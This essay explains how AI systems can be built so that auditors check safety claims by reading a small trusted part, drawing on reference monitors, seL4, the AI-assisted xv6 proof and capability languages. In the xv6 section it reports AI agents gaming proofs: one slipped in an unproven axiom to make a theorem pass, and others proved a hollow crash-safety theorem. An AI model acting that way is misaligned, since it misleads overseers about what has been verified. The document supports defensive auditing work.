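# Designing AI systems so that outside auditors can check safety claims locally

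## What it means to check a safety claim locally

A safety claim about a computer system states that the system will not do some specified harmful thing, under stated assumptions. The claim is locally checkable if an outsider can confirm it by inspecting a small part of the system, without understanding the rest. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have for decades designed programs so that a short piece of code determines what the much longer rest of the program can do. This is harder with AI systems because their largest part is a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers adjusted by a training process. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

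An auditor is a person or body outside the developer who checks the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two jobs that auditors do. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or characterises a system and the organisation running it. A local check is a demanding kind of verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more loosely, counting a claim as verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. It also warns that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

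### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts mailbox. The agent reads incoming email, picks out the invoices, decides which are due, pays them through the company's bank, and each evening writes the finance manager a note about what it paid and why. The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and carries out its actions. The model can only request a payment, say of €4,200 into a certain account, and the harness turns that request into a call to the bank. The boundary is the interface through which a model's outputs become effects on the world. For this agent, it consists of the call to the bank and the evening note.

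The developer makes three claims to the company:

1. No payment goes to an account off the approved list (the payee claim).
2. The agent never misleads its user about what it paid and why (the honesty claim).
3. The model now running is the one that the auditors tested (the identity claim).

A finance manager would want all three. An auditor would have to check each one quite differently, and the payee claim is the easiest to start with.

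### The definition

Divide the system into a small part, K, and everything else, R. A claim P is local to K if K combined with any R whatever satisfies P. Writing K[R] for the complete system:

*for every R, K[R] satisfies P.*

The auditor reads K, P and the assumptions, and can ignore R because the statement covers every possible R, including one that a thief wrote.

For the payee claim, K might be a payment gate of about a hundred lines of code. The gate holds the only credential that the bank accepts, and it sends a payment only if the requested account number is in the approved list. If a fraudster emails to say that a supplier has changed banks, the model may be deceived and request a payment to the new account, but the lookup will fail and no money will move. The auditor therefore doesn't need to find out how the model handles fraudulent email.

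Researchers on secure compilation, who study how to translate programs without losing their protections, already had a term for this. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a partial program "robustly satisfies" a property if the property holds whatever adversarial program is linked to it. In *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023), the attacker is an arbitrary surrounding program that may interact with the component through any feature of the programming language. Moon and Varshney (2026) applied the same idea to AI agents in *Containment Verification*. Their proof represents the model as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action of the types the harness accepts. The proof must hold for every such action, so it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model or what the model is trying to do.

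"Any R whatever" assumes that R, however hostile, can affect the world only through K. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and they say their theorem does not cover an agent that can open its own network connection or exploit a bug in the operating system. For the payment gate, the auditor would want to know whether any other code holds a bank credential and who can edit the approved list. If the agent can add suppliers by itself, a hostile R can add a fraudster to the list and then pay them, so K has to include whatever controls the list. Some of these questions about the gate's surroundings take more work to answer than reading the gate itself.

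This is why security engineers speak of a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a claim to hold. "Trusted" here means relied on, not proven trustworthy. The base includes K, along with things the auditor usually assumes work correctly, such as the compiler, the operating system and the processor. In the agent design in *Right to History* (2026), for example, the trusted base is a single kernel, or core program, containing an event log, a ledger, a boundary checker, a validator for incoming data and a component that produces proofs for auditors. The language model, the external tools and the network are untrusted and sit outside it. This separates K cleanly from R, but *Right to History* explicitly assumes that the kernel is correct and leaves a machine-checked proof of it for future work.

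Checks can be more or less local. The effort of a local check depends on the small part being checked and the wording of the claim, and does not grow with the whole system. If the developer replaces the model with one a hundred times larger, the auditor's work on the payee claim stays the same. This is very useful because developers replace their models every few months. The work does grow if the developer doubles the size of the gate or writes an approved list with forty kinds of exception.

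The definition also restricts what P can be. A claim that the agent pays every valid invoice on time cannot be local to the gate, since an R that never sends a request would break it. The gate can enforce only claims of the form "this never happens", where a finite record of events is enough to show a violation. For example, a bank statement showing one payment to an unlisted account would show that the payee claim had been violated. A gate that blocked every payment would satisfy the payee claim but be useless.

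### How a local check differs from testing

The usual alternative is end-to-end evaluation, which means running the complete system on tasks and attacks and observing what it does. Suppose testers send the invoice agent 10,000 emails and see no payment to an unlisted account. If those emails are a fair random sample of what the agent will meet, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (found by solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 for p). A company that receives a million such emails a year could still make up to about 300 bad payments. The sample is also no longer fair if a fraudster writes emails designed to trick the agent.

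Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by how many situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody tried, a distributional one covers an assumed distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the model could emit. They place red teaming (paying people to attack the system) at the empirical level and training methods for good behaviour no higher than the distributional level. The ranking is sound within its scope, but it doesn't show which harms each method can address. Testing is still useful alongside the proof, because the proof concerns a mathematical description of the harness that leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware. Moon and Varshney also ran the finished program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions to check that it recorded only the permitted ones.

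Brundage and colleagues say an auditor makes an abstraction error when they evaluate a component in isolation and treat the result as enough to judge the whole system or the company. A local check avoids part of this problem because P is a statement about the entire agent, K[R], even though the auditor reads only K. But the finance manager would still make the error if they heard "no payment goes to an unlisted account" and concluded that the agent is safe with money. The gate does not stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice, or paying ten times what the company owes.

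### A small part, a short proof, a short claim

When people call a system easy to audit, they may mean that it has a small part to inspect, a short proof to check, or a short claim to understand. A system can have one of these without the others.

Because a fifty-line gate is small, an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that it enforces a policy file of four thousand rules, but still not know the combined effect of those rules.

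Formal verification saves the auditor a different kind of work. It means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking the steps, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. When a machine checks the proof, the length of the proof matters less than the size and reliability of the checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the output of solvers, large programs that decide whether logical formulas have solutions. The auditor does not have to trust the solver to be free of bugs, because it must supply a certificate with each answer for the checker to accept or reject. These checkers removed the need to trust Z3, a widely used solver, when verifying Rust programs with a tool called Verus, at least for the code that the project evaluated. Users still had to trust kernels, compilers,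 a few parsers and the specifications. Such a proof can cover a large program, so the fact that it is quick to check does not imply that some small part of the system determines whether the claim is true.

A correct proof can still be misleading if its specification is flawed. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specifications, and in one trial the model left blank the field that should have recorded the sensitive action. The rule about that field then held trivially because there was nothing for it to forbid. The result passed the proof checker and all three filters that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications, so somebody had to read the claim to notice that it was empty.

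By contrast, anyone can read the honesty claim in a few seconds, but it is far from clear how to state it precisely enough for a machine to check.

### Why honesty and identity need other checks

The honesty claim does not fit the definition. "Any R whatever" includes a model that writes lies, so K would have to check every note before it reached the finance manager and block the misleading ones. To do that, K would need to interpret the note, have a record of what the agent had really paid, and have some estimate of what the manager already believes. To check the "why", it would also need information about what led the model to its decision. A component that could do all this would closely resemble another language model, and nobody could read it in an afternoon.

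Part of the claim can still be checked locally. The harness could print a table of payments straight from the bank's records, with payee, amount and date, and give the model no way to alter it. The claim that the table matches the bank's records is then local, because it concerns only a small piece of code. The model's prose beneath the table could still mislead. It might hide a doubtful invoice among accurate details, or give a respectable reason for a payment that the model made because of instructions in an email. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from the scope of their method because these properties depend on what the output means. To check them, an auditor has to look inside the model or observe the whole agent over many cases.

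Even careful reading of the harness's source code does little to check the identity claim, because the code looks the same whichever model a server has loaded. Suppose the auditors tested a model in March, and in June the company is sending its email to a server that they cannot see. They need attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software and data a machine has loaded. The auditors keep a fingerprint of the model they tested, a short number computed from the whole file, and compare it with the fingerprint that the hardware signs. The comparison is equally quick for small and huge models, but it depends on the hardware and on the maker's signing keys.

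A matching fingerprint does not show auditors whether the model is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation alone cannot convince outsiders that the running code has a particular trustworthy property unless they also see the code. Conversely, a cryptographic proof that code satisfies a safety property does not establish that a given agent is running that code. The payee claim therefore also depends on a kind of identity claim, since reading the payment gate is little help if a different gate is in service. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses that case by letting a user confirm cryptographically that a declared guardrail (a filter on an agent's tool calls or replies) ran when the agent produced a given response.

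### Why the question is live

Outside audits of leading AI developers are moving from proposal to practice. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also explained that the company cannot publish everything its safety case rests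 on, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the public has to take the evaluators' word for what they saw. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Both problems would ease if auditors could settle enough of the important claims by reading a few hundred stable lines for each.

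### Four views and two questions

People who work on this disagree about where an auditor should look. Some think developers should make the safety claim about the software around the model, as with the payment gate, and make the boundary narrow enough that every dangerous effect has to pass through code a person can read. Others would make the model itself checkable, by finding parts of the network that are enough to settle a claim or by training networks whose properties can be proved. On this view, even something like the honesty claim might one day have a small K. A third group thinks harm arises from the model, the harness, the users and the company together, so auditors must test the whole system and study the organisation behind it. A fourth view, based on the identity claim, is that any audit's findings are worth little until someone can prove which system the auditors tested and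 that the same system is now running.

A developer could adopt all four at once, and the main disagreement is over how far each can be relied on. That depends largely on whether the harms that matter can be specified at a boundary. Readable gates will help a great deal if most of those harms resemble a payment to the wrong account, but they will miss the more important ones if most resemble a misleading note. The views also differ on whether checking the parts is enough to support a claim about the whole. An auditor might find the gate correct, the model well behaved in tests and the fingerprint in order, and the company might still lose money through some combination of the three that nobody checked.

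## Small trusted bases and machine-checked proofs

The payment gate is a small example of what security engineers call a reference monitor, a component that applies the access rules to every attempted access. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anyone who could run programs on such a machine could attack its operating system from inside. The study reported that commercial systems could not withstand such attacks because their designers had planned only for accidents. Every known attempt by specialist teams to break into these systems had succeeded. Anderson thought that even a failed attempt would have left a system's security unknown, because the result depends heavily on who is on the team.

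Anderson's panel wanted a design that people could check, and it set three requirements for a reference monitor. Every access must go through the monitor. Those it restrains must not be able to tamper with it. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. For the payment gate, the auditor checks the first requirement by asking whether any other code holds a bank credential, and the second by asking who can edit the approved list.

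Anderson also warned that developers have little chance of adding security to a finished system. In an ordinary operating system, the code that controls access is spread across many places, and without a unifying design nobody can tell whether every place that needs a check has one. An auditor can read a small part instead of the whole system only if the developers built the system around that part.

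### Separation kernels

Engineers then built operating systems around a security kernel, a core program that performed all the trusted functions. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed giving the kernel a much smaller job. A separation kernel makes one processor behave like several separate machines that can exchange information only along a few known communication lines. Rushby assigned enforcement of the security policy to trusted functions inside some of these machines rather than to the kernel. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained that under the older design, a kernel that performs every trusted function tends to become large, complex and unstructured.

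The invoice agent's developer could use a separation kernel to put the language model and the mailbox in one compartment and the payment gate and the bank credential in another, with a single channel between them. The auditor would then need to know that the kernel provides no other channel and that the gate checks the list. The claim about the kernel has nothing to do with payments, so one careful check could serve thousands of unrelated systems.

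Defining "separate" precisely enough for a proof took some work. In *Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) tried the two established methods, access-control verification and information-flow verification, on a toy kernel whose only policy was isolation, and found that neither was adequate on its own. Rushby proposed proving that each user of the shared machine sees the same behaviour they would see on an idealised machine. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, noting that meeting them did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

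### What the seL4 proofs establish

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, meaning that it keeps only a minimum of code in the processor's privileged mode and runs everything else, including file systems and device drivers, as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a mainstream system would have many thousands of bugs.

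The central result about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, on any input and after any history. If the specification requires the kernel to refuse a message from a program that lacks the right to send it, the code refuses it. Anyone can therefore learn how the kernel behaves by reading the specification instead of the code. The proof also rules out common attacks on operating systems, such as overflowing the stack or reading past the end of an array, because the specification doesn't allow them.

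A correct kernel could still have a poor specification. Heiser points out that no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect of it, since those expectations are informal. But researchers can prove particular properties of the specification, and for seL4 they proved that it can enforce three:

- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn information that it has no right to read.
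- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data that it has no right to change.
- **Availability:** a program cannot deprive others of the resources they are entitled to.

Combined with the proof of functional correctness, these proofs show that the properties hold for the code as well as the specification. The kernel's design helps a great deal with availability, because the kernel never allocates memory for itself after it starts. It gives all free memory to the first program that runs, and a program that needs the kernel to store something must supply the memory from its own share. So no program can starve the others by exhausting the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof depends on seL4's use of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name a resource and grant the right to use it.

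The correctness proof covers seL4's C code, but processors run machine code. GCC, the compiler that translates the C code, has hundreds of thousands of lines and almost certainly some bugs. It might also interpret C differently from the proof, because the language's definition is ambiguous. The seL4 researchers therefore checked the compiler's output instead of the compiler. A separate set of tools proves that the machine code means what the correctness proof takes the C code to mean. This removes GCC from the trusted computing base.

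The proofs still assume that the hardware works as described and that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. By Anderson's argument, this is weak evidence that the kernel is secure, and the case for it rests on the proofs.

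### Why proofs used to be so expensive

The first proof of functional correctness covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting investment in reusable frameworks, and 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 24 lines per line of code. Heiser argues that only a component that many systems will reuse can justify this expense, although conventional methods for highly assured software cost at least as much without providing any guarantees.

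Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. A likely reason is that these proofs depend on invariants, facts about the system's data that must always remain true. Every operation must preserve every invariant. If a specification twice as long has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, there are four times as many pairs to check.

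Because proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, verifying a mainstream operating system by the same manual methods is infeasible. A system of ten million lines is nearly 1,200 times the size of the code that the seL4 team verified. If its specification were longer in the same proportion, the proof would take about 1.4 million times the effort, or some 15 million person-years.

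Splitting the system into modules helps. Suppose that verifying a specification of size *n* costs *n*² units of work, and divide it into *k* equal modules that people can verify separately. Each module costs (*n*/*k*)², so the total is

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

Ten modules would cut the work to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the interfaces between modules also need specifications, which almost certainly increase the total. If they increased it by half, the work would be 2.25*n*²/*k*, and ten modules would save about 78 per cent instead of 90. The formula also leaves out the work of proving that the modules fit together. Splitting seL4 into modules could save little work, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

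LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's university builds on the seL4 kernel, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. Because seL4 enforces the interfaces between components, researchers can verify each one in isolation. Heiser reports that automated tools seem able to do this, and expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

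### AI agents and the xv6 proof

Machine-checked proofs became much cheaper in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in the language of the Rocq proof checker, or roughly 240 per line of code. AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of those lines, and other tools generated the rest. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude, plus some rented computers.

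Even if both researchers had worked all of those days, the total would be little more than half a person-year, compared with 11 for seL4. The comparison is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified file systems before, built on an existing logic and processor model, and did not prove confidentiality. But xv6 has a file system inside its kernel and runs on several cores at once, and its developers had not designed it for verification. The proof also covers the code that starts the machine, which the seL4 proofs assume is correct.

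The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. In one kernel bug, a program asked to write to a file, and the kernel copied part of the data before finding that the rest was not in readable memory. The kernel reported an error but left the partial write in its temporary storage, so people reading the file saw the new data at first and the old data later. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug when they tried to prove that the kernel logs every change to the disk.

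People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of prompts and report that the agents were poor at inventing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise statement of what they wanted. In May, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) had seen a similar division of labour on a much smaller scale when they verified cryptographic code for *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. AI provers handled routine reasoning about control flow and simple arithmetic, while people chose the specifications and found the loop invariants.

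Proofs that take less work to produce are also easier to keep up to date. The xv6 proof covers one exact file of machine code, so almost any change to the source code breaks parts of the proof. The researchers moved to a new version of the source 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof, and just over 12 hours in the worst case. An auditor can now ask for a new proof with each release without requiring years of work.

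### How to accept a proof without reading it

Nobody has read all 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof, and nobody needs to, because a proof checker verifies every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it took great ingenuity. Building and checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

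George Necula and Peter Lee described the general pattern in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. Their example was the packet filter, a small program that an application gives to the operating system to select the network traffic the application wants. For speed, the filter runs inside the kernel, where a malicious filter could overwrite anything. The kernel publishes a policy, for instance that a filter may access only the packet and a small scratch area. Whoever writes the filter attaches a proof that its machine code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the filter at full speed. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered filter still obeys the policy, so the kernel doesn't need to know who wrote the filter.

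With a small proof checker, an outside auditor can leave all the demanding work to the developer without having to trust them. The same applies to AI provers. Klaus and colleagues checked every AI-written proof with the small core of the proof checker Lean, so a wrong guess by the AI could waste time but could not make a false theorem pass.

The auditor still has to know what the theorem means. For the xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen, Kaashoek and Zeldovich counted the lines of definition on which the statement depends:

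| What the auditor reads | Lines |
|---|---|
| What the screen may show after each command | 1,591 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
| Devices, such as the disk controller | 1,797 |
| The initial disk contents | 37 |
| The RISC-V processor, in a public model called Sail | 21,212 |

That comes to nearly 26,000 lines, about four times the length of the kernel. The kernel's source code is shorter, but to find a bug like the partial write in it, a reviewer has to imagine the ways many activities might interleave across several cores. A reader of the definitions only has to judge whether they describe the right machine and the right behaviour. The processor model is also public, and the same reading can serve for any other program verified against it. The definitions need not grow if the kernel doubles in size, so the check is local despite its length.

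The auditor also relies on Rocq's checking core, the translator that turns the Sail model into Rocq's language, and a script that copies the kernel's machine code into the proof. The auditor does not have to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the machine code that the compiler produced.

During the project, an agent could not prove that the kernel creates files correctly, because a bug elsewhere in the kernel made the claim false. The agent added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers noticed because their system automatically listed every axiom on which the main theorem depended. Besides confirming that the proof passes the checker, an auditor can use Rocq to list the same axioms.

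The other incident was harder to catch. The agents had proved that the file system survives power failures, but their theorem assumed that the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The theorem was true and passed the proof checker, like the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's trial, but it was useless in practice because it did not show that files saved to the disk would survive. One of the agents' design documents mentioned the problem in a long list of details, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

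### What the xv6 theorem covers

If a user types "echo hello world", the verified system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem covers several such commands and their combinations, for any timing of events across eight cores and any number of power failures.

Like the payee claim, the theorem only rules out certain behavior, so a machine that never produced output would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system in an emulator to confirm that it does produce output. They did not prove noninterference, the property that secret or untrusted inputs cannot influence designated outputs, so one program on xv6 might learn another's data without violating the theorem. The seL4 proofs go further in this respect.

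The theorem covers programs that nobody has verified. The researchers added a sandbox, a restricted environment where a user can run any program. A program in the sandbox can compute, start other programs and use files that were already open when it began, but it cannot open or delete files or kill other processes. No program in the sandbox can corrupt the kernel or change any file except through those already open to it.

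This guarantee has the same form as the definition of a local claim, with the kernel and the sandbox as K and the unknown program as R. To prove the part about the kernel, the researchers described the processor while it runs an ordinary program, leaving open which instruction comes next and what values the program has stored. They then showed that after any instruction the processor might fetch, either the same description still fits or control has passed to the kernel at an entry point that the kernel chose. Repeating the argument covers a run of any length. The first attempt at the proof failed because the description assumed that the processor was always awake, while RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put it to sleep. Sleeping is harmless, since the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but the researchers had to add it to the description.

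However, once someone has run a sandboxed program, the theorem allows any screen output until the machine restarts, because the program can still print and might display a fake prompt to deceive the user.

### Bugs in the trusted base

A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, and both the xv6 project and a test of a verified compression library found bugs in what had been assumed correct.

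One bug was in the Sail model of the processor. Processors keep a table of which parts of memory a program may use, and they mark entries as the program uses them. In the model, one core could mark an entry without checking that it was still valid. If another core had just deleted the entry to free the memory, marking it restored it, and the program regained access to memory that was no longer its own. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when they could not prove a fact about the table. The model's developers confirmed the bug.

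This bug came to light because the model allowed behaviour that a correct processor would not show, which made the proof fail. It is more dangerous for a model to leave out something that real machines do, because the proof may then succeed even though the guarantee is false on the actual computer. Some RISC-V processors, for example, can keep running old instructions from a cache after a new program has replaced them in memory. One of xv6's ten kernel bugs was that it lacked the instruction to clear this cache. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's first published version, from September, did not model this cache behaviour, and a kernel with the bug would pass a proof based on such a model.

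To look for errors of this kind, the researchers wrote 77 small test programs and ran them on an emulator. They also ran those that applied on a physical circuit board and a simulated processor. Then they tried to show that the model allowed every result they had seen, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but the model of the disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes did not. They corrected that mismatch but left another, in how the processor remembers recent entries from its memory table, because fixing it was beyond the project's scope. So the proof covers every execution of the model, but the evidence that the model matches real hardware comes from tests, which have the limits that Anderson described.

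Ten AI agents wrote and verified the compression library lean-zip in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test in April 2026 in which the blogger removed the theorems and documentation and set a Claude agent to attack the code. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

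It did find two flaws outside the verified code. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified and which used the file sizes stated in an archive without checking them. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't rule out this flaw, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can write an archive by hand.

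The more serious flaw was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. The sum is a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if *n* is 2^64 − 1, the result is 23. The program then reserves only 23 bytes and may copy far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. A crafted 156-byte archive was enough to trigger the overflow, and attackers have long used overflows like this to take control of programs.

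Neither flaw contradicts the proofs, since one was in unverified code and the other in the trusted base. An auditor who can do only limited testing should focus most of it on those two places. A trusted base shared by many programs deserves particular attention. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time and every program that used it to store an array of bytes. A single correction to the runtime, which was pending when the post appeared, would fix the cause for all of them.

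## Capability systems and software written to be reviewed

An auditor who has read the payment gate and found it correct still has to make sure that no other code in the harness can reach the bank. In most programming languages this means reading the whole harness, because any part of a program can do whatever the whole program may do. Suppose the harness includes a library that extracts text from PDF invoices. The library doesn't need access to the bank, but it could read the bank credential from the disk and make a payment. In a capability system, each part of a program starts with no access and can use only what other parts give it. The auditor can then check what the harness gives the library without having to read the library's code.

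### The confused deputy

Most operating systems control access with lists of who may use each file. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks whether the program or its user has permission. A capability is a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it, so the system doesn't need to look up permission.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) explains the difference with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that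 file, but the compiler did, so the system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the customer, and its request to open a file did not indicate which of them it was acting for. None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to its home directory, because some users had a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

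Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

Tymshare then let programs state which of their two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening files also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program.

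With capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a token for it.

A stricter access list that let the compiler write only to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and destroyed the statistics. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reject the common belief that access-list and capability systems are formally equivalent. Both can represent the same table of who may use what, but only a capability ties each request to the particular permission that justifies it.

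Hardy also reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than comparable systems with access lists. Hardy had an interest in this claim as senior architect at Key Logic, which built its operating system KeyKOS on capabilities.

### Following references instead of reading code

The seL4 kernel uses capabilities to separate whole programs. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), uses them to separate objects within a program. An object combines data with the operations that other code may perform on it. In an object-capability language, code can access an object only through a reference to it. Files and network connections are objects too, so code without a reference to a file cannot use it. Knowing an object's memory address does not give code access, because the language has no way to turn a number into a reference.

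An object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another object, Carol, in only four ways:

1. Initial conditions: Bob already held the reference when the analysis began.
2. Creation: Bob created Carol, and so holds the first reference to the new object.
3. Endowment: the object that created Bob had a reference to Carol and gave it to Bob at that moment.
4. Introduction: a third object, Alice, has references to both Bob and Carol and passes Bob the one to Carol.

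None of these ways can connect two objects that had no chain of references between them. A reviewer can therefore draw a graph with a node for each object and an arrow for each reference, and a piece of code can affect at most what it can reach in that graph. If the harness gives the PDF library only the bytes of one invoice and takes back only text, the library can reach only that data and any objects it creates. To check this, the reviewer has to read the few lines that call the library, however long the library is.

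The graph alone often gives too high a bound. The code that handles the model's requests holds a reference to the payment gate, and the gate holds one to the bank. Judging only by the graph, the request handler could do anything with the company's money. To get a tighter bound, the reviewer reads the gate's code and confirms that it forwards only payments to listed accounts and never gives away its reference to the bank. Miller distinguishes permission, which is what an object may use directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other objects. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both, with separate bounds based on the graph and on the objects' behaviour.

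The principle of least authority is that each part of a program should have only the authority it needs for its job. In an example from Miller's thesis, two objects, which he calls facets, share a hidden counter. One can only raise the count and the other can only lower it. If a car park gave the first to its entrance barrier and the second to its exit barrier, a faulty entrance barrier could never lower the count. Groups of objects interact by the same rules as single objects, so a reviewer can treat a group as one large object. The reviewer can then check a large program coarsely before looking more closely at the parts that matter.

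The same reasoning works across a network. In Miller's language, E, a reference to an object on another machine contains the fingerprint of that machine's public key and a long random number identifying the object. The fingerprint prevents other machines from impersonating that one. The number is secret, so nobody can use the object without learning the number from someone who already knows it. A corrupted machine can misuse every reference that its objects hold, but no others. The scheme relies on standard cryptography, and people have to exchange the first reference in another secure way, such as reading it out over the phone.

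### Joe-E

Java already prevents programs from using arithmetic on memory addresses to forge references, but other features let code get around the four rules. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close) removed those features and kept the rest of the language. A Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that also passes a verifier, which checks one source file at a time.

The first example in the Joe-E paper is a log that other code can add to but not alter. The class is about ten lines long. It keeps the text in a private field and offers one operation, which appends to the text. In Java, reading the class isn't enough to establish that nobody can delete an entry, because code anywhere in the application could use reflection, a facility for inspecting a running program, to open the private field. A reader would have to search the entire application to rule this out, whereas in Joe-E they need to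 read only the class itself.

| Java feature | What it allows | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Native methods, which run code from outside Java | Any behaviour at all, including forged references | Forbidden |
| Reflection | Access to private fields | Only a safe part remains |
| Global variables | Any code can use whatever they hold | They may hold only data that can never change |
| Library calls that open files by name | Any code can reach the disk | Only vetted calls remain |
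| Exceptions that carry objects | A private reference can escape to a distant caller | They may carry only data that can never change |
| Finalizers, which run when the system discards an object | An attacker can rescue an object that failed its own checks | Forbidden |
| Continuing after a serious error | An attacker can use an object that stopped halfway through an update | Forbidden |

The rule about exceptions prevents a leak that reviewers could easily miss. An exception is an object that code sends back to its callers when something goes wrong. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob lends a private capability to Chuck for one task. If Chuck throws an exception containing the capability and Bob doesn't catch it, Alice receives the capability. A reviewer who read only Bob's code would find no sign of this.

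These rules let Mettler and colleagues write short classes that protect something valuable. In their example of an online game, a Currency object grants the right to create money, while a Purse object can only hold and transfer money. A reviewer can read those two classes and confirm that players cannot create money by trading with each other, even if all the game's other Joe-E code is malicious. The trusted computing base for that property is a few dozen lines, plus Joe-E and Java. Other properties of the game can have different small trusted computing bases.

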